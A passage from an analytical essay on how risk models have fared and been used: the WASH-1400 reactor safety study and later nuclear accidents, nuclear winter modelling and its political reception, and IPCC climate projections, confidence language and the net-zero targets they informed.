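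On January 18, 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. Its chairman told Congress that the commission no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable (Hendrie, 1979). The commission still supported wider use of PRA. Staff could use it to rank accident sequences or compare designs, but could not make the study's probabilities the principal basis for any decision. This division was sensible because an error that inflates every sequence by the same factor doesn't change the ranking. An omitted common cause can change it, because it can affect one sequence far more than another.

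### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, ten weeks after that statement, pumps failed in the secondary cooling system of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A maintenance error kept the backup pumps from delivering water. A relief valve opened as pressure rose and then stuck open, but a control room indicator made it appear closed. Operators misread what was happening and shut down the main coolant pumps, and part of the core melted. The public received no significant dose of radiation.

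WASH-1400 had identified small losses of coolant and operator error as major contributors to the risk of a core melt, whereas regulators had focused on the sudden rupture of a large pipe. The accident confirmed that ranking. It also fit the study's finding that most core melts would do little harm outside the plant.

The NRC had the right ranking of accident risks but did not act on it. Six months before the Three Mile Island accident, Lewis and colleagues complained that neither the NRC's research nor its regulation reflected the importance of small leaks and human error. Congress's audit office, the GAO, reviewed eight investigations of the accident in *Three Mile Island* and found that the NRC had known about many of the plant's deficiencies for some time but had not considered most of them important.

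The reviewers also had a blind spot. They were impressed by the operators at Browns Ferry and thought WASH-1400 had probably underrated how much people can do to stop an accident. They did warn that operators could make an accident much worse in ways that are hard to analyze, as operators later did at Three Mile Island.

The accident is weaker evidence about the study's headline frequency of one melt in 20,000 reactor-years. Lewis and colleagues had counted some 300 reactor-years of commercial experience with the largest American reactors. The chance of a melt that early is about 1.5 percent at the headline frequency, and about 7 percent at one in 4,000, the pessimistic end of the study's range. A single accident can't settle whether the estimate was too low or the industry was unlucky, but it should have made people more inclined to think the estimate was too low.

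### From safety goals to risk-informed regulation

Tom Wellock, the NRC's historian, writes in the agency's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) that PRA had been dead for two months when the accident revived it. Commissions investigating the accident called for more risk assessment. According to Wellock, PRA later succeeded because its users no longer had to prove that reactors were safe and could concentrate on making them safer.

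Rasmussen's team found that the largest single contributor to core-melt risk in one of the two plants they studied was a problem with check valves, which are supposed to stop water flowing backward. By 1978 operators had dealt with it in the reactors it affected. WASH-1400 also singled out station blackout, in which a plant loses both grid power and its own backup generators, but the NRC did not issue a rule on it until 1988.

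In 1986 the commission adopted numerical safety goals. A reactor should add no more than 0.1 percent to either a nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident or their risk of dying of cancer. WASH-1400 estimated that an American had about a 1 in 1,600 chance of accidental death each year, so the first goal allows an added risk of about one in 1.6 million. The study had estimated the risk to a person living near a plant at one in five billion, about 3,000 times lower. On these figures, existing plants met the goal, and would have met it even if the study had been wrong by a large factor. Regulators also adopted a simpler benchmark, a core-damage frequency of no more than one in 10,000 per reactor-year.

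The NRC then repeated the exercise on five plants. Following one of the lessons of the Lewis report, it commissioned an outside peer review of the 1989 draft, because the results would help shape its policy on severe accidents. The new study discussed failures that engineers had barely recognized in 1975, such as leaking seals on the main coolant pumps. The NRC warned alongside the results that core-damage frequencies below one in 100,000 per reactor-year "should be viewed with caution", because a PRA may leave events out.

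In a 1995 policy statement, the commission called for more use of PRA in all regulatory matters, as far as the methods and data allowed, to complement the older engineering rules. This approach is usually called "risk-informed" regulation, as opposed to "risk-based" regulation, in which decisions would rest on the numerical risk estimate alone.

Plant owners who want to change their equipment or testing schedules can submit a calculation of how much the change would raise the core-damage frequency. Under guidance from 1998, an increase of less than one in a million per year counts as very small, and the NRC will not normally consider an increase above one in 100,000. Inspectors use the same arithmetic to judge how serious a fault is. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that has long criticized the industry, gives the example of a broken emergency pump.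 In the simplified accident above, losing one of the two pumps would raise the core-melt frequency from about one in a million to one in 100,000 while the pump was out of service.

Regulators require a nuclear plant to have a containment building, backup systems and safety margins even when its estimated accident risk is low. These protect against failures that the risk model omits. Regulators also keep protection against sabotage largely outside the calculation because an attacker, unlike a random equipment failure, can target a plant's weak points. Analysts face the same difficulty when they apply these methods to AI-enabled attacks.

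### Predicted accidents and actual ones

The world's power reactors have run for a little over 20,000 reactor-years. At WASH-1400's rate, about one core should have melted in that time. Five cores have melted in three accidents: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. (Some counts add fuel damage at early and experimental reactors.) If the expected number of accidents was one, the chance of three or more was about 8 percent. Counting cores instead of accidents gives a rate of roughly one melt per 4,000 reactor-years, which is at the pessimistic edge of the range that Lewis and colleagues called too narrow.

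The three meltdowns at Fukushima had a common cause that affected the whole site. An earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and less than an hour later a tsunami flooded all but one of its emergency diesel generators. If six generators each fail once in 100 attempts, and the failures are independent, all six fail together once in a trillion attempts. That calculation didn't apply at Fukushima because the same flood disabled several generators at once. The resulting sequence was close to the station blackout that WASH-1400 had singled out 36 years earlier, so the event tree was right about what would follow, but the first event was more likely than anyone had expected. Japanese regulators had not required operators to assess the risk from tsunamis probabilistically.

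Critics see the record as a sign that risk studies describe an ideal plant. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies: Failing the Grade* (2000) listed assumptions that contradict experience. The studies assumed that plants always meet safety requirements, although the NRC received reports of more than a thousand violations a year. They assumed that designs contain no mistakes, that aging does no damage and that reactor vessels never fail, although brittle steel had forced the Yankee Rowe plant in Massachusetts to close. They also assumed that workers make far fewer errors than they do. Chernobyl fits this criticism well, because operators there had disabled safety systems to carry out a test.

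The industry's defenders reply that WASH-1400 described American water-cooled reactors, and that Chernobyl had a different design and no comparable containment building. They can also point out that American reactors have had one core melt in about 5,000 reactor-years, and that chance could easily explain the difference from the quarter of a melt the study predicts. An industry contractor's report, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, argued that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high, though it conceded that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13. Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis group, said some forty years later that WASH-1400 had missed no important accident sequences and that its frequencies were "more or less right".

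Budnitz is too generous about the sequences, given the pump seals and the fires, but his case on the frequencies is fair for American plants. The Union of Concerned Scientists is right about the assumptions, which matter most where the predicted frequency is lowest. The NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety replied to the group's report in a letter titled *Union of Concerned Scientists Report, "Nuclear Plant Risk Studies: Failing the Grade"*. The committee said that abandoning the method would be a disservice to the nation, but acknowledged that the critics had worked from summaries because they could not get the full studies, and told the NRC to make access easier.

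The operating record is too short to test the smallest estimates of core melt frequency. American reactors have run for about 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another core melt. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, that rules out only rates above about one melt per 1,500 reactor-years. Designers of some newer reactors calculate rates below one per million reactor-years. At that rate, the world's roughly 440 reactors would average less than one core melt every 2,000 years.

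## Nuclear winter models and their political use

Engineers could eventually check their predictions of reactor accidents against real ones, but nobody has a comparable record for the climate after a nuclear war. So since the early 1980s scientists have combined models from several fields to estimate how much the Earth would cool under smoke from burning cities and how many people would then starve. The best-known result came from an early, very simple climate model. Carl Sagan, the astronomer and television presenter who helped produce the result, publicized it almost two months before the paper appeared.

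### From warheads to famine

Military analysts supply a scenario that specifies how many weapons explode, how large they are and what they hit. Physicists who study weapons effects estimate the area that catches fire, and fire scientists estimate how much fuel it holds and how much soot the fire makes. Atmospheric scientists calculate how much of the soot rises into the stratosphere. Rain washes smoke out of the lower air within weeks, but soot in the stratosphere can stay for years, absorbing sunlight and leaving the ground cold and dim. Climate modelers estimate how the soot changes temperature and rainfall, agronomists estimate how much of the harvest is lost as a result, and economists and nutrition researchers estimate how many people die from the lost harvests.

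The early links amount to a multiplication:

soot in the stratosphere = number of fires × area per fire × fuel per unit of area × share of fuel that becomes soot × share of soot that gets high enough

If each of the five factors could be twice or half the best estimate, the answer could be wrong by a factor of 32 when all the errors point the same way. Independent errors partly cancel, so the combined uncertainty would be closer to a factor of five.

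In the next link, the share of direct sunlight that gets through a cloud of particles is e^(−τ), where τ is the cloud's optical depth. In December 1984 the CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter*, an assessment that has since been declassified, noted that reasonable changes in the assumed properties of the particles could move τ from 0.02 to 3. That would cut the share of light getting through from about 98 percent to about 5 percent. Once the sky is nearly black, more smoke hardly darkens it further, so an error in the amount of soot can decide the result for a small war but matter much less for a very large one.

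### The 1983 study and its revisions

*Nuclear Winter* appeared in *Science* on December 23, 1983. It is usually called TTAPS, after the initials of Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan, who wrote it. The study grew out of research on Martian dust storms, in which the dust warmed the upper air and cooled the surface. The idea of adding smoke came from a 1982 article by Paul Crutzen and John Birks. The editors of the environmental journal *Ambio* had asked Crutzen to cover the atmosphere for a special issue on nuclear war. Martin (1988), in *Nuclear winter*, connects the special issue with the peace movement of the time.

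The main TTAPS scenario was a war with 10,400 weapons and a total yield of 5,000 megatons, about a fifth of it aimed at cities and industry. Fires produced 225 million tons of smoke, and explosions at ground level raised 960 million tons of fine dust. In the northern midlatitudes, less than 5 percent of sunlight reached the ground for over a week. Land temperatures fell from a normal average of 13°C to around −20°C within about a month and stayed below freezing for about three months.

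TTAPS also modeled smaller wars. A 100-megaton attack on about 100 cities, using 1,000 weapons, caused severe cooling, while a 3,000-megaton attack that avoided cities caused less. This suggested that burning cities mattered more than total megatonnage. However, the CIA pointed out that the 100-megaton case and the main scenario used different assumptions about smoke, so their results were not directly comparable.

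The one-dimensional climate model represented the atmosphere as a single column of air, so it could not show winds carrying warmth from the oceans over cold continents. It also dealt crudely with the removal of smoke by rain. But scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory, who had no reason to want the result, had reached a similar one in an internal study that August. Portside's *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (2024) describes their scenario, in which 6,300 warheads cooled northern land by 5 to 10°C on average and the middle of continents by up to 30°C. The scientists assumed that smoke would move through a normal atmosphere because they had no tools to do better, but they called this assumption "clearly not valid". Edward Teller, Livermore's founder, looked for ways to refute TTAPS but conceded in print that nobody had ruled out nuclear winter.

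In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research, published a reappraisal in *Foreign Affairs* based on three-dimensional models. When the models included oceans, winds and rain, a summer war cooled northern land by about 10°C, for weeks rather than months. People began to talk of "nuclear autumn". Thompson and Schneider thought the chance of human extinction was vanishingly small, but they still expected grave damage to farming in countries far from the war.

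The new name probably made the problem sound smaller than it was, since a drop of 10°C in July can destroy a harvest. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper 2024), a review from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, reports that improved models of the early 1990s gave average land cooling of 10 to 20°C, so later models did not consistently predict less cooling.

The Kuwait oil fires of 1991 tested one step in the nuclear winter models, the rise of smoke into the stratosphere. Early that year, as war approached, Sagan and several colleagues warned that smoke from burning oil wells might rise high enough to disrupt farming across much of South Asia. Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 wells. The smoke darkened the sky over the Gulf, but little of it reached the stratosphere, and Asia's harvests were spared. Fred Singer, a physicist who had debated Sagan on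 television, wrote in an article for the Independent Institute that the smoke rained out after a few days, and he dismissed the whole TTAPS hypothesis as politics in disguise. Sagan later admitted in a book that the warning had been wrong.

Singer concluded too much from the Kuwait fires. Oil wells burn as hundreds of separate fires, whereas a burning city can become a firestorm, a single mass fire with a powerful central updraft. But the episode still counts against the forecasters' judgment. They had been confident about how high the smoke would rise, the least understood step in their argument, in the only case where anyone could check it within months.

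### The dispute over soot

Research almost stopped after the Cold War. It revived in 2007, when Alan Robock, Toon and others modeled a war in which India and Pakistan exploded 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs over each other's cities. In their model, the fires put about 5 million tons of soot into the upper air, which cooled the world by an average of 1.25°C for several years and reduced precipitation by 10 percent. For comparison, the eruption of Tambora in 1815 cooled the Earth by about 1°C and caused crop failures in Europe and North America the following year.

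The same group also modeled a war between the United States and Russia that produced 150 million tons of soot. Global temperatures fell by 7 to 8°C, more than the difference between today's climate and the last ice age, and were still 4°C lower after a decade. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), a blog post attacking the theory, misleadingly treats the contrast between Robock's "single-digit" cooling and the −25°C of 1983 as a collapse of the theory. The 1983 figure is a temperature on land during the worst weeks of a superpower war, while Robock's figures are drops in the yearly average for the whole planet, including the oceans.

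Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos made a better challenge in 2018. They used the same India–Pakistan war scenario and climate model with which Michael Mills and others had found a maximum cooling of 1.6°C, but replaced the assumed height of the soot with a detailed simulation of a burning city. Much less soot reached the stratosphere, and none of their runs produced a nuclear winter. Because each step in the chain could be replaced separately, and Reisner's team kept the war and the climate model the same, everyone could see that the two teams disagreed about the fires.

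Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen replied that Reisner's simulated fire was not typical of dense South Asian cities, which hold more fuel and would be more likely to produce a firestorm. A rough calculation shows how much the soot estimate depends on the amount of fuel. Several of the studies assume that each bomb burns 13 square kilometers, as at Hiroshima, so 100 bombs burn 1,300. To put 5 million tons of soot into the upper air, each square meter must supply almost 4 kilograms. If 2 percent of the fuel turns into soot, nearly 200 kilograms of fuel must burn per square meter, even if no soot rains out. Parts of a crowded city might hold that much fuel, but a suburb would not.

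Scientists at Livermore then simulated the same war with different amounts of fuel. They found a larger effect on the climate than Reisner had, but a shorter one than Mills had. The dispute is therefore partly about facts that researchers could collect in peacetime, such as what buildings are in Karachi or Mumbai and how they burn. Scouras and colleagues recommend surveys of likely targets, which earlier teams could not afford.

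### Famine estimates and the National Academies

Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022), in *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock*, extended nuclear winter modelling to deaths from famine. They used models of major crops and wild fisheries to estimate how many people the remaining food could support after each of six hypothetical wars, which produced between 5 and 150 million tons of soot. They estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia.

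These figures are widely quoted without their conditions. The estimate of 2 billion deaths is for India–Pakistan wars that produce several times as much soot as the 100-bomb scenario that Los Alamos disputed. The headline estimates also assume that countries stop trading food, which is plausible in a panic but is a guess about politics. Most importantly, Xia and colleagues take the quantity of soot as given. If Reisner is right about the fires, the same bombs would cause a much smaller famine, and the crop models cannot test whether he is right. The conclusion is more secure for the largest war, because food losses would still be enormous even if the soot estimate were several times too high.

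The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that Congress ordered in 2021, did no modeling of its own and did not estimate how much cooling or famine any particular war would cause. It concluded that uncertainty accumulates along the whole causal chain and is greatest in the fires and their emissions and at the end, where the outcome depends on how people behave. It criticized older studies for assuming tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, or the use of every weapon in an arsenal, when the use of about half was more likely. For future work it proposed four baseline wars, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads, and asked government agencies to organize projects in which several teams run the same cases through different models.

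Comparing models would help expose structural uncertainty. It is strange that this was still a recommendation 42 years after TTAPS. The committee's caution about numbers also has a drawback, because a military planner who reads that the effects are highly uncertain, but is given no range, may keep treating them as zero.

### What reached Moscow and Washington

People who took part in the debate have credited nuclear winter with helping to end the arms race. The best evidence is an interview in Salon's *Mikhail Gorbachev explains what's rotten in Russia* (2000), in which Gorbachev said that Russian and American models had shown a nuclear war would be extremely destructive to all life, and that this knowledge "was a great stimulus to us". Frank von Hippel, a physicist who had earlier helped to review the Reactor Safety Study, also told the documentary maker Retro Report that Gorbachev had said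 nuclear winter affected his thinking.

Gorbachev was describing his own motives, so his account deserves some weight. But he gave it fifteen years later, when he headed an environmental organization, in answer to a question about the environment as well as weapons.

Evidence from the time shows that Soviet leaders knew of the theory. Yevgeny Velikhov, the physicist who organized Soviet research on it, said he had personally briefed the foreign minister, the defense minister and the former chief of the general staff. In December 1984, three months before he took power, Gorbachev traveled to Britain with Velikhov and met Margaret Thatcher near London. According to China Daily's *Gorby VS Thatcher* (2014), Gorbachev lectured her on the horrors of nuclear winter while waving a newspaper diagram of the superpowers' arsenals.

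That same month the CIA and other American agencies concluded that Moscow was using nuclear winter mainly to turn Western opinion against American weapons. They reported that Soviet scientists privately admitted large uncertainties while publicly calling the effects certain. They had seen no significant military interest in the research and expected no change in Soviet forces because of it. Gorbachev's lecture fits both this account and his own, since a diplomat would have used the argument whether or not it influenced him. The agencies had their own reasons to suspect propaganda, and their analysts acknowledged that they did not know what Soviet leaders privately believed.

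Their claims about the Soviet models were better supported. These models relied almost entirely on American ideas, data and computer code, so they could share the American models' mistakes, yet the press had reported them as independent confirmation of TTAPS. Vladimir Aleksandrov, the leading Soviet modeler, had obtained two versions of a climate model on visits to the United States and ran a simplified one in Moscow.

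Ronald Reagan brought up nuclear winter in an interview in February 1985, saying that "a great many reputable scientists" were warning that nobody would win a nuclear war. Reagan knew of the theory, then, but the interview doesn't show that it changed his mind, because he had already said in a radio address in April 1982, before TTAPS, that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. He also cited nuclear winter in support of the Strategic Defense Initiative, his plan for a missile shield, which Sagan opposed. The Defense Department's report to Congress, *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (Weinberger 1985), accepted that the issue was serious and found that it strengthened the case for existing policy.

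The models changed what the American government studied. Congress held hearings, required the Defense Department to report on nuclear winter twice, and directed the administration to seek joint studies with the Soviet Union. The Los Angeles Times' *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on 'Nuclear Winter' Study* reported that Richard Perle, a senior Pentagon official, rejected joint research in a clash with Sagan in March 1985. A consultants' report to the Pentagon that year found that officers planning nuclear attacks did not consider how much smoke their targets would produce.

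Historians disagree about how much nuclear winter models influenced politics. Lawrence Badash, who wrote the fullest history, concluded that nuclear winter did little to shape policy. Rubinson (2014), in *The Global Effects of Nuclear Winter*, argues that it influenced the debate in both the United States and the Soviet Union. His strongest evidence is that Soviet dissidents used the theory to accuse their government of hiding the danger. One of them, Vladimir Brodsky, was tried and imprisoned for his protests. Scouras and colleagues find no definitive evidence that the models contributed significantly to arms reductions.

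The treaty Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987 supports the skeptics. It abolished ground-launched missiles of short and intermediate range, but left each country with more than 20,000 nuclear warheads. Sagan had estimated that a war using somewhere between 500 and 2,000 warheads could trigger nuclear winter. Leaders acting on the models would have wanted much deeper cuts, or at least a policy of sparing cities. The models may well have strengthened Gorbachev's wish to end the arms race, but nobody has found a decision that is better explained by the models than by his economic problems or Reagan's existing dislike of nuclear weapons.

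### Publicity before publication

Sagan publicized the TTAPS work before other scientists could read the published paper, but the complaint that it was unreviewed is not quite fair. The team had circulated a long draft by the spring of 1983, and other scientists reviewed it at a meeting in Boston that April. Sagan's article in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper magazine, appeared on October 30. Knoblauch (2014), reviewing Rubinson's work, describes a campaign with a public relations firm, a tour of college campuses and a television discussion that reached tens of millions of people. Sagan (1983), a *Foreign Affairs* article that cites TTAPS as "in press", already called for cutting arsenals to a small percentage of their existing size.

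Sagan based that call on the threshold of 500 to 2,000 warheads, which was falsely precise. According to the CIA assessment, the climate responds to the amount of smoke, which depends on yields, targets, weather and season as well as the number of weapons, and the effects worsen gradually instead of starting at a fixed number. Political leaders need a number to aim for, but a model that simulated a single column of air could not support the one Sagan gave.

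The science lost some credibility because of the campaign. George Rathjens of MIT called nuclear winter the worst misrepresentation of science to the public that he could remember, and in 1986 the climatologist Kerry Emanuel wrote in *Nature* that the subject was notorious for its "lack of scientific integrity". When three-dimensional models gave milder results, ordinary scientific revision looked like a retreat. Officials who disliked disarmament had an excuse to ignore the work. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway trace part of the hostility to committed defenders of Reagan's weapons programs, who would have been hostile anyway.

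In the years after the campaign, more than 25 researchers in four countries produced eleven comprehensive studies, which counts in its favor. Publicity was not the only reason for this work, since Livermore and the National Academy of Sciences had both begun before the *Parade* article. By 1987 researchers were publishing only one or two papers a year, and by 1994 they had practically stopped, although nobody had refuted the central claim. The end of the Cold War explains most of that decline. When the field revived, much of the money came from foundations and disarmament groups, including Swedish Physicians against Nuclear Weapons, which left the new results open to the same suspicion as the earlier ones.

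Sagan was right to tell people about a possible catastrophe before scientists had settled its size, because a war could have started before they did. CIA analysts thought that cooling a tenth as severe as TTAPS predicted might still ruin crops in some regions. That was reason enough for alarm, and unlike the threshold, it would have remained valid after the 1986 revisions.

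## Climate models in the IPCC's assessments

Climate scientists have long run routine model comparisons, which the National Academies were still recommending for nuclear winter in 2025. Dozens of groups run the same cases through their models, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body founded in 1988, reviews what they publish. The IPCC runs no models and does no research of its own. Volunteer scientists assess the literature in three working groups, which cover the physical science, the impacts of climate change, and mitigation (cutting emissions or removing carbon from the air). Governments then approve a summary of each report line by line.

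### Two kinds of model and how they join

A physical climate model divides the atmosphere and oceans into a grid of cells, typically about 100 kilometers across and stacked in layers. For each cell and each short time step, a computer calculates how air, water and heat move, using the laws of conservation of mass, momentum and energy. Clouds are smaller than the cells, so modelers represent them with simplified formulas. Given a future path of greenhouse gases, the model projects temperatures, rainfall, sea ice and many other variables.

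The IPCC uses process-based integrated assessment models (IAMs) to estimate what physics cannot predict, such as how much coal people will burn. These models describe power stations, factories, vehicles and farmland in some detail, including their costs and lifetimes. The modeler chooses rates of population and economic growth and a limit on emissions or warming. The model then searches for a cheap way to meet demand for energy and food within that limit. The result is a pathway, a year-by-year account of emissions and the technologies used. These IAMs take the climate target as given, whereas DICE weighs the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming.

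To join the two kinds of model, researchers agreed on a common set of scenarios, the Shared Socio-economic Pathways. IAM teams turn five storylines about population, wealth, education and technology into emissions. SSP5-8.5, for example, combines the fifth storyline, rapid growth on fossil fuels, with 8.5 watts of extra heating, or "forcing", per square meter of the Earth's surface in 2100. In the sixth round of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP6), modeling groups around the world ran the same scenarios and delivered their results in the same file format, with the same names and units for each variable. A crop scientist can therefore replace one climate model with another without rewriting anything. The IPCC's *Future global climate*, the chapter on projections in the Sixth Assessment Report, relies mainly on these runs.

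IAM teams submitted more than 3,000 pathways to the mitigation researchers for the Sixth Assessment, too many to run through a large climate model, which can take months of supercomputer time to simulate a century. The IPCC instead used emulators, simple models adjusted to reproduce the large models' global temperatures. *Technical Summary* (Arias, Bellouin and colleagues, 2021), the digest of the assessment's physical science, reports that the mitigation group used the emulators to sort its pathways by how much warming each would cause.

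This is composability on a scale no other field in the risk debates has reached, but it has drawbacks. A questionable scenario affects every study that uses it. SSP5-8.5 assumes an enormous expansion of coal that now looks very unlikely, yet many researchers treated the scenario as business as usual. The connection also runs mostly one way. In most of the pathways, the economy grows as assumed no matter how much the planet warms, because the IAMs leave out the damage from warming.

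### Fifty years of temperature projections

Climate modelers have published projections for long enough that others can check them. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2001 with later measurements, up to 2017. Ten matched the observed warming within the margin of error, four were too warm and three were too cool.

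A projection can fail because the physics is wrong or because the modeler guessed future emissions badly. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues compared how much warming each model produced for a given amount of forcing:

implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

The factor of 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, in watts per square meter, so the result is in degrees per doubling. By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections agreed with observations.

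The best-known case is the projection that James Hansen of NASA presented to the US Senate in 1988. Of his three scenarios, the one he considered most plausible overestimated warming over the next three decades by about 54 percent. Part of the error came from the scenario's forcing, which grew 27 percent faster than actual forcing, mainly because Hansen expected more methane and more halocarbons, which include the refrigerants that governments began restricting under the Montreal Protocol. Skeptics have cited the overestimate as proof that climate models exaggerate, but correcting for the forcing (1.54 divided by 1.27) leaves the model about 20 percent too sensitive, which is within the uncertainty of the measurements.

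Some of the early successes were partly luck. Several models from the 1970s assumed that the air warms as soon as carbon dioxide rises, ignoring the time the oceans take to absorb heat, which made them too sensitive. They also left out all other greenhouse gases, which made the forcing too small, and the two errors partly canceled. The test is also lenient where the record is short, because the margin of error is then wide enough to include almost any projection. Still, the world seemed to have been cooling for decades when those models appeared, so anyone extending the recent trend would have got the direction wrong.

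The record covers the planet's average temperature, the quantity that basic physics constrains most tightly. Arias and colleagues report that CMIP6 models still misplace rainfall, particularly over tropical oceans, and express low confidence in simulations of how ice sheets might become unstable. Models that predict the global average well may still predict an ice sheet's collapse badly, and such a collapse is closer to what people mean by a catastrophe.

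### The models that ran hot

Researchers summarize a climate model by its equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual warming after carbon dioxide doubles. About a fifth of CMIP6 models gave 5°C or more, according to Zeke Hausfather, quoted in Climate Foresight's *The “hot model” problem*. Some of these high values came from changes in how the models represent clouds outside the tropics. The new representations were more realistic in several respects, so modelers could not simply dismiss the high values as a bug.

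Earlier assessments usually took the models' average as the best estimate and their spread as the uncertainty, which BloombergQuint's *Why Are Some Climate Models Running Red Hot?* calls "model democracy". This would have worked badly with CMIP6. If four models put the sensitivity at 3°C and a fifth puts it at 5.5°C, the average is 3.5°C, and it would rise further if another group submitted a second version of the hot model. Many groups borrow code from each other, so their models are neither independent nor a random sample of the models scientists could have built, and their spread is a poor measure of structural uncertainty.

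The Sixth Assessment used other evidence about sensitivity from the warming since the nineteenth century, the physics of individual feedbacks, and reconstructions of ice ages and ancient warm periods. Some of the models with a sensitivity above 5°C or below 2°C gave temperatures for those ice ages and warm periods that were outside the range of the reconstructions. The report combined all this evidence to reach a best estimate of 3°C.

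To estimate warming by the end of this century, the IPCC first narrowed the CMIP6 results using observations. It then ran an emulator set to the assessed sensitivity and averaged the two ranges, as one of its figures shows. Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle hot models*, by researchers who had worked on the problem, calls the result "assessed global warming". It exists only for a few quantities, such as global temperature, so someone studying floods or heatwaves in one region still has to download results from individual models, including the hot ones.

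As an example of what can go wrong, Climate Foresight cites a study that projected a mass extinction of ocean species under a high-emissions scenario in which the world warmed by 18°C by 2300. Arias and colleagues give a range of 6.6 to 14.1°C by that date for SSP5-8.5. In *Climate simulations* (2022), a comment in *Nature*, Hausfather and others urged all climate researchers to weigh models by the evidence, as the IPCC had done. Five scientists, including Jonah Bloch-Johnson and Maria Rugenstein, disagreed in a letter titled *Climate impact assessments should not discount 'hot' models* (2022).

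Hausfather is right about best estimates, but the assessed range for climate sensitivity does not exclude 5°C. The hot models are therefore useful to a planner who wants to know how bad things could get, if the planner labels them as unlikely cases and doesn't assign them a fifth of the total probability.

### Likelihood and confidence

The IPCC has two scales for expressing how sure its authors are. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out the current version, and a diagram from the IPCC shows that authors of the Sixth Assessment still followed it. Likelihood is a probability expressed in words:

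| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Confidence, rated from "very low" to "very high", is a judgment about the basis for a finding. It rises with the amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and with how much experts agree. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to treat confidence as a probability, and not to write "about as likely as not" when they don't know.

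The Sixth Assessment's finding on climate sensitivity uses both scales. As quoted in an IPCC list of corrections, the very likely range runs from 2°C (high confidence) to 5°C (medium confidence). The IPCC therefore assigned at least a 90 percent probability to that range, but trusted its evidence against a low sensitivity more than its evidence against a high one, a difference the range alone would not show.

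The IPCC's likelihood scale resembles Ord and colleagues' probability of a disaster if the safety argument is sound, and its confidence scale resembles their probability that the argument is sound. Ord and colleagues combine the two probabilities into a total, but the IPCC deliberately keeps its scales separate. This avoids inventing a number for something nobody can measure, though a reader who has to make a decision then has no way to combine "likely" with "medium confidence".

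Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, so they suggest that authors write down their own estimates before any discussion. They add that experts tend to underestimate structural uncertainty. A careful vocabulary doesn't fix either problem, and readers may not interpret it as intended. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* points to research in which people gave widely different numbers when asked what such words meant. "Likely" is particularly loose, since it formally covers any probability from two-thirds to certainty.

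The mitigation working group has mostly avoided likelihood terms for the economy and policy. Its emissions pathways therefore come with no probability that the world will follow them, which politicians and journalists easily miss.

### From the 1.5°C pathways to net-zero laws

In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments promised to hold warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. They also asked the IPCC for a report on 1.5°C of warming, which few studies had examined. Teams working on integrated assessment models (IAMs) produced new emissions pathways in time for the report, which the IPCC published in October 2018.

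The most influential finding in the IPCC's 2018 special report, *Global Warming of 1.5°C*, is that in pathways with little or no overshoot of 1.5°C, global carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45 percent between 2010 and 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. Net zero means that people remove as much carbon dioxide as they emit. In pathways for 2°C, emissions reach net zero around 2070.

A week after publication, British ministers asked the Climate Change Committee, their official adviser, whether to tighten the country's target, which was then an 80 percent cut in emissions from 1990 levels by 2050. The committee used the IPCC's pathways to work out what the world would have to do, and reasoned that a rich country with a long history of emissions should move faster than average. In May 2019 it recommended net zero for all greenhouse gases by 2050, and Parliament changed the law the following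 month.

New Zealand used the pathways even more directly. Its 2019 climate law required methane from livestock and waste to fall 24 to 47 percent below 2017 levels by 2050. Those figures mark the middle half of the reductions in farm methane across the IPCC's 1.5°C pathways. The range reflected disagreement among models about global reductions from 2010 levels, but legislators applied it to one dairy-exporting country. In 2025 the government moved to lower the target to between 14 and 24 percent.

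The UN Foundation's *Inside the IPCC* credits the 2018 report with permanently changing the global conversation on climate. The foundation exists to support the UN, so the sequence of events in London and Wellington is better evidence of the report's influence. The report wasn't the only cause. Sweden had legislated for net zero in 2017, the Paris Agreement already called for a balance between emissions and removals after 2050, and Britain had mass protests in the spring of 2019. The report contributed the date for net zero and the link to 1.5°C, and no one has shown that nuclear winter models contributed as much.

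The need for net zero comes from physics rather than from the IAMs, because warming rises almost in proportion to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted. Arias and colleagues put the likely range at 1.0 to 2.3°C per trillion tonnes of carbon. In 2018, people emitted about 42 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, which contains 11.5 billion tonnes of carbon. At that rate, the world warms by 0.11 to 0.26°C per decade, and warming continues until net emissions are close to zero.

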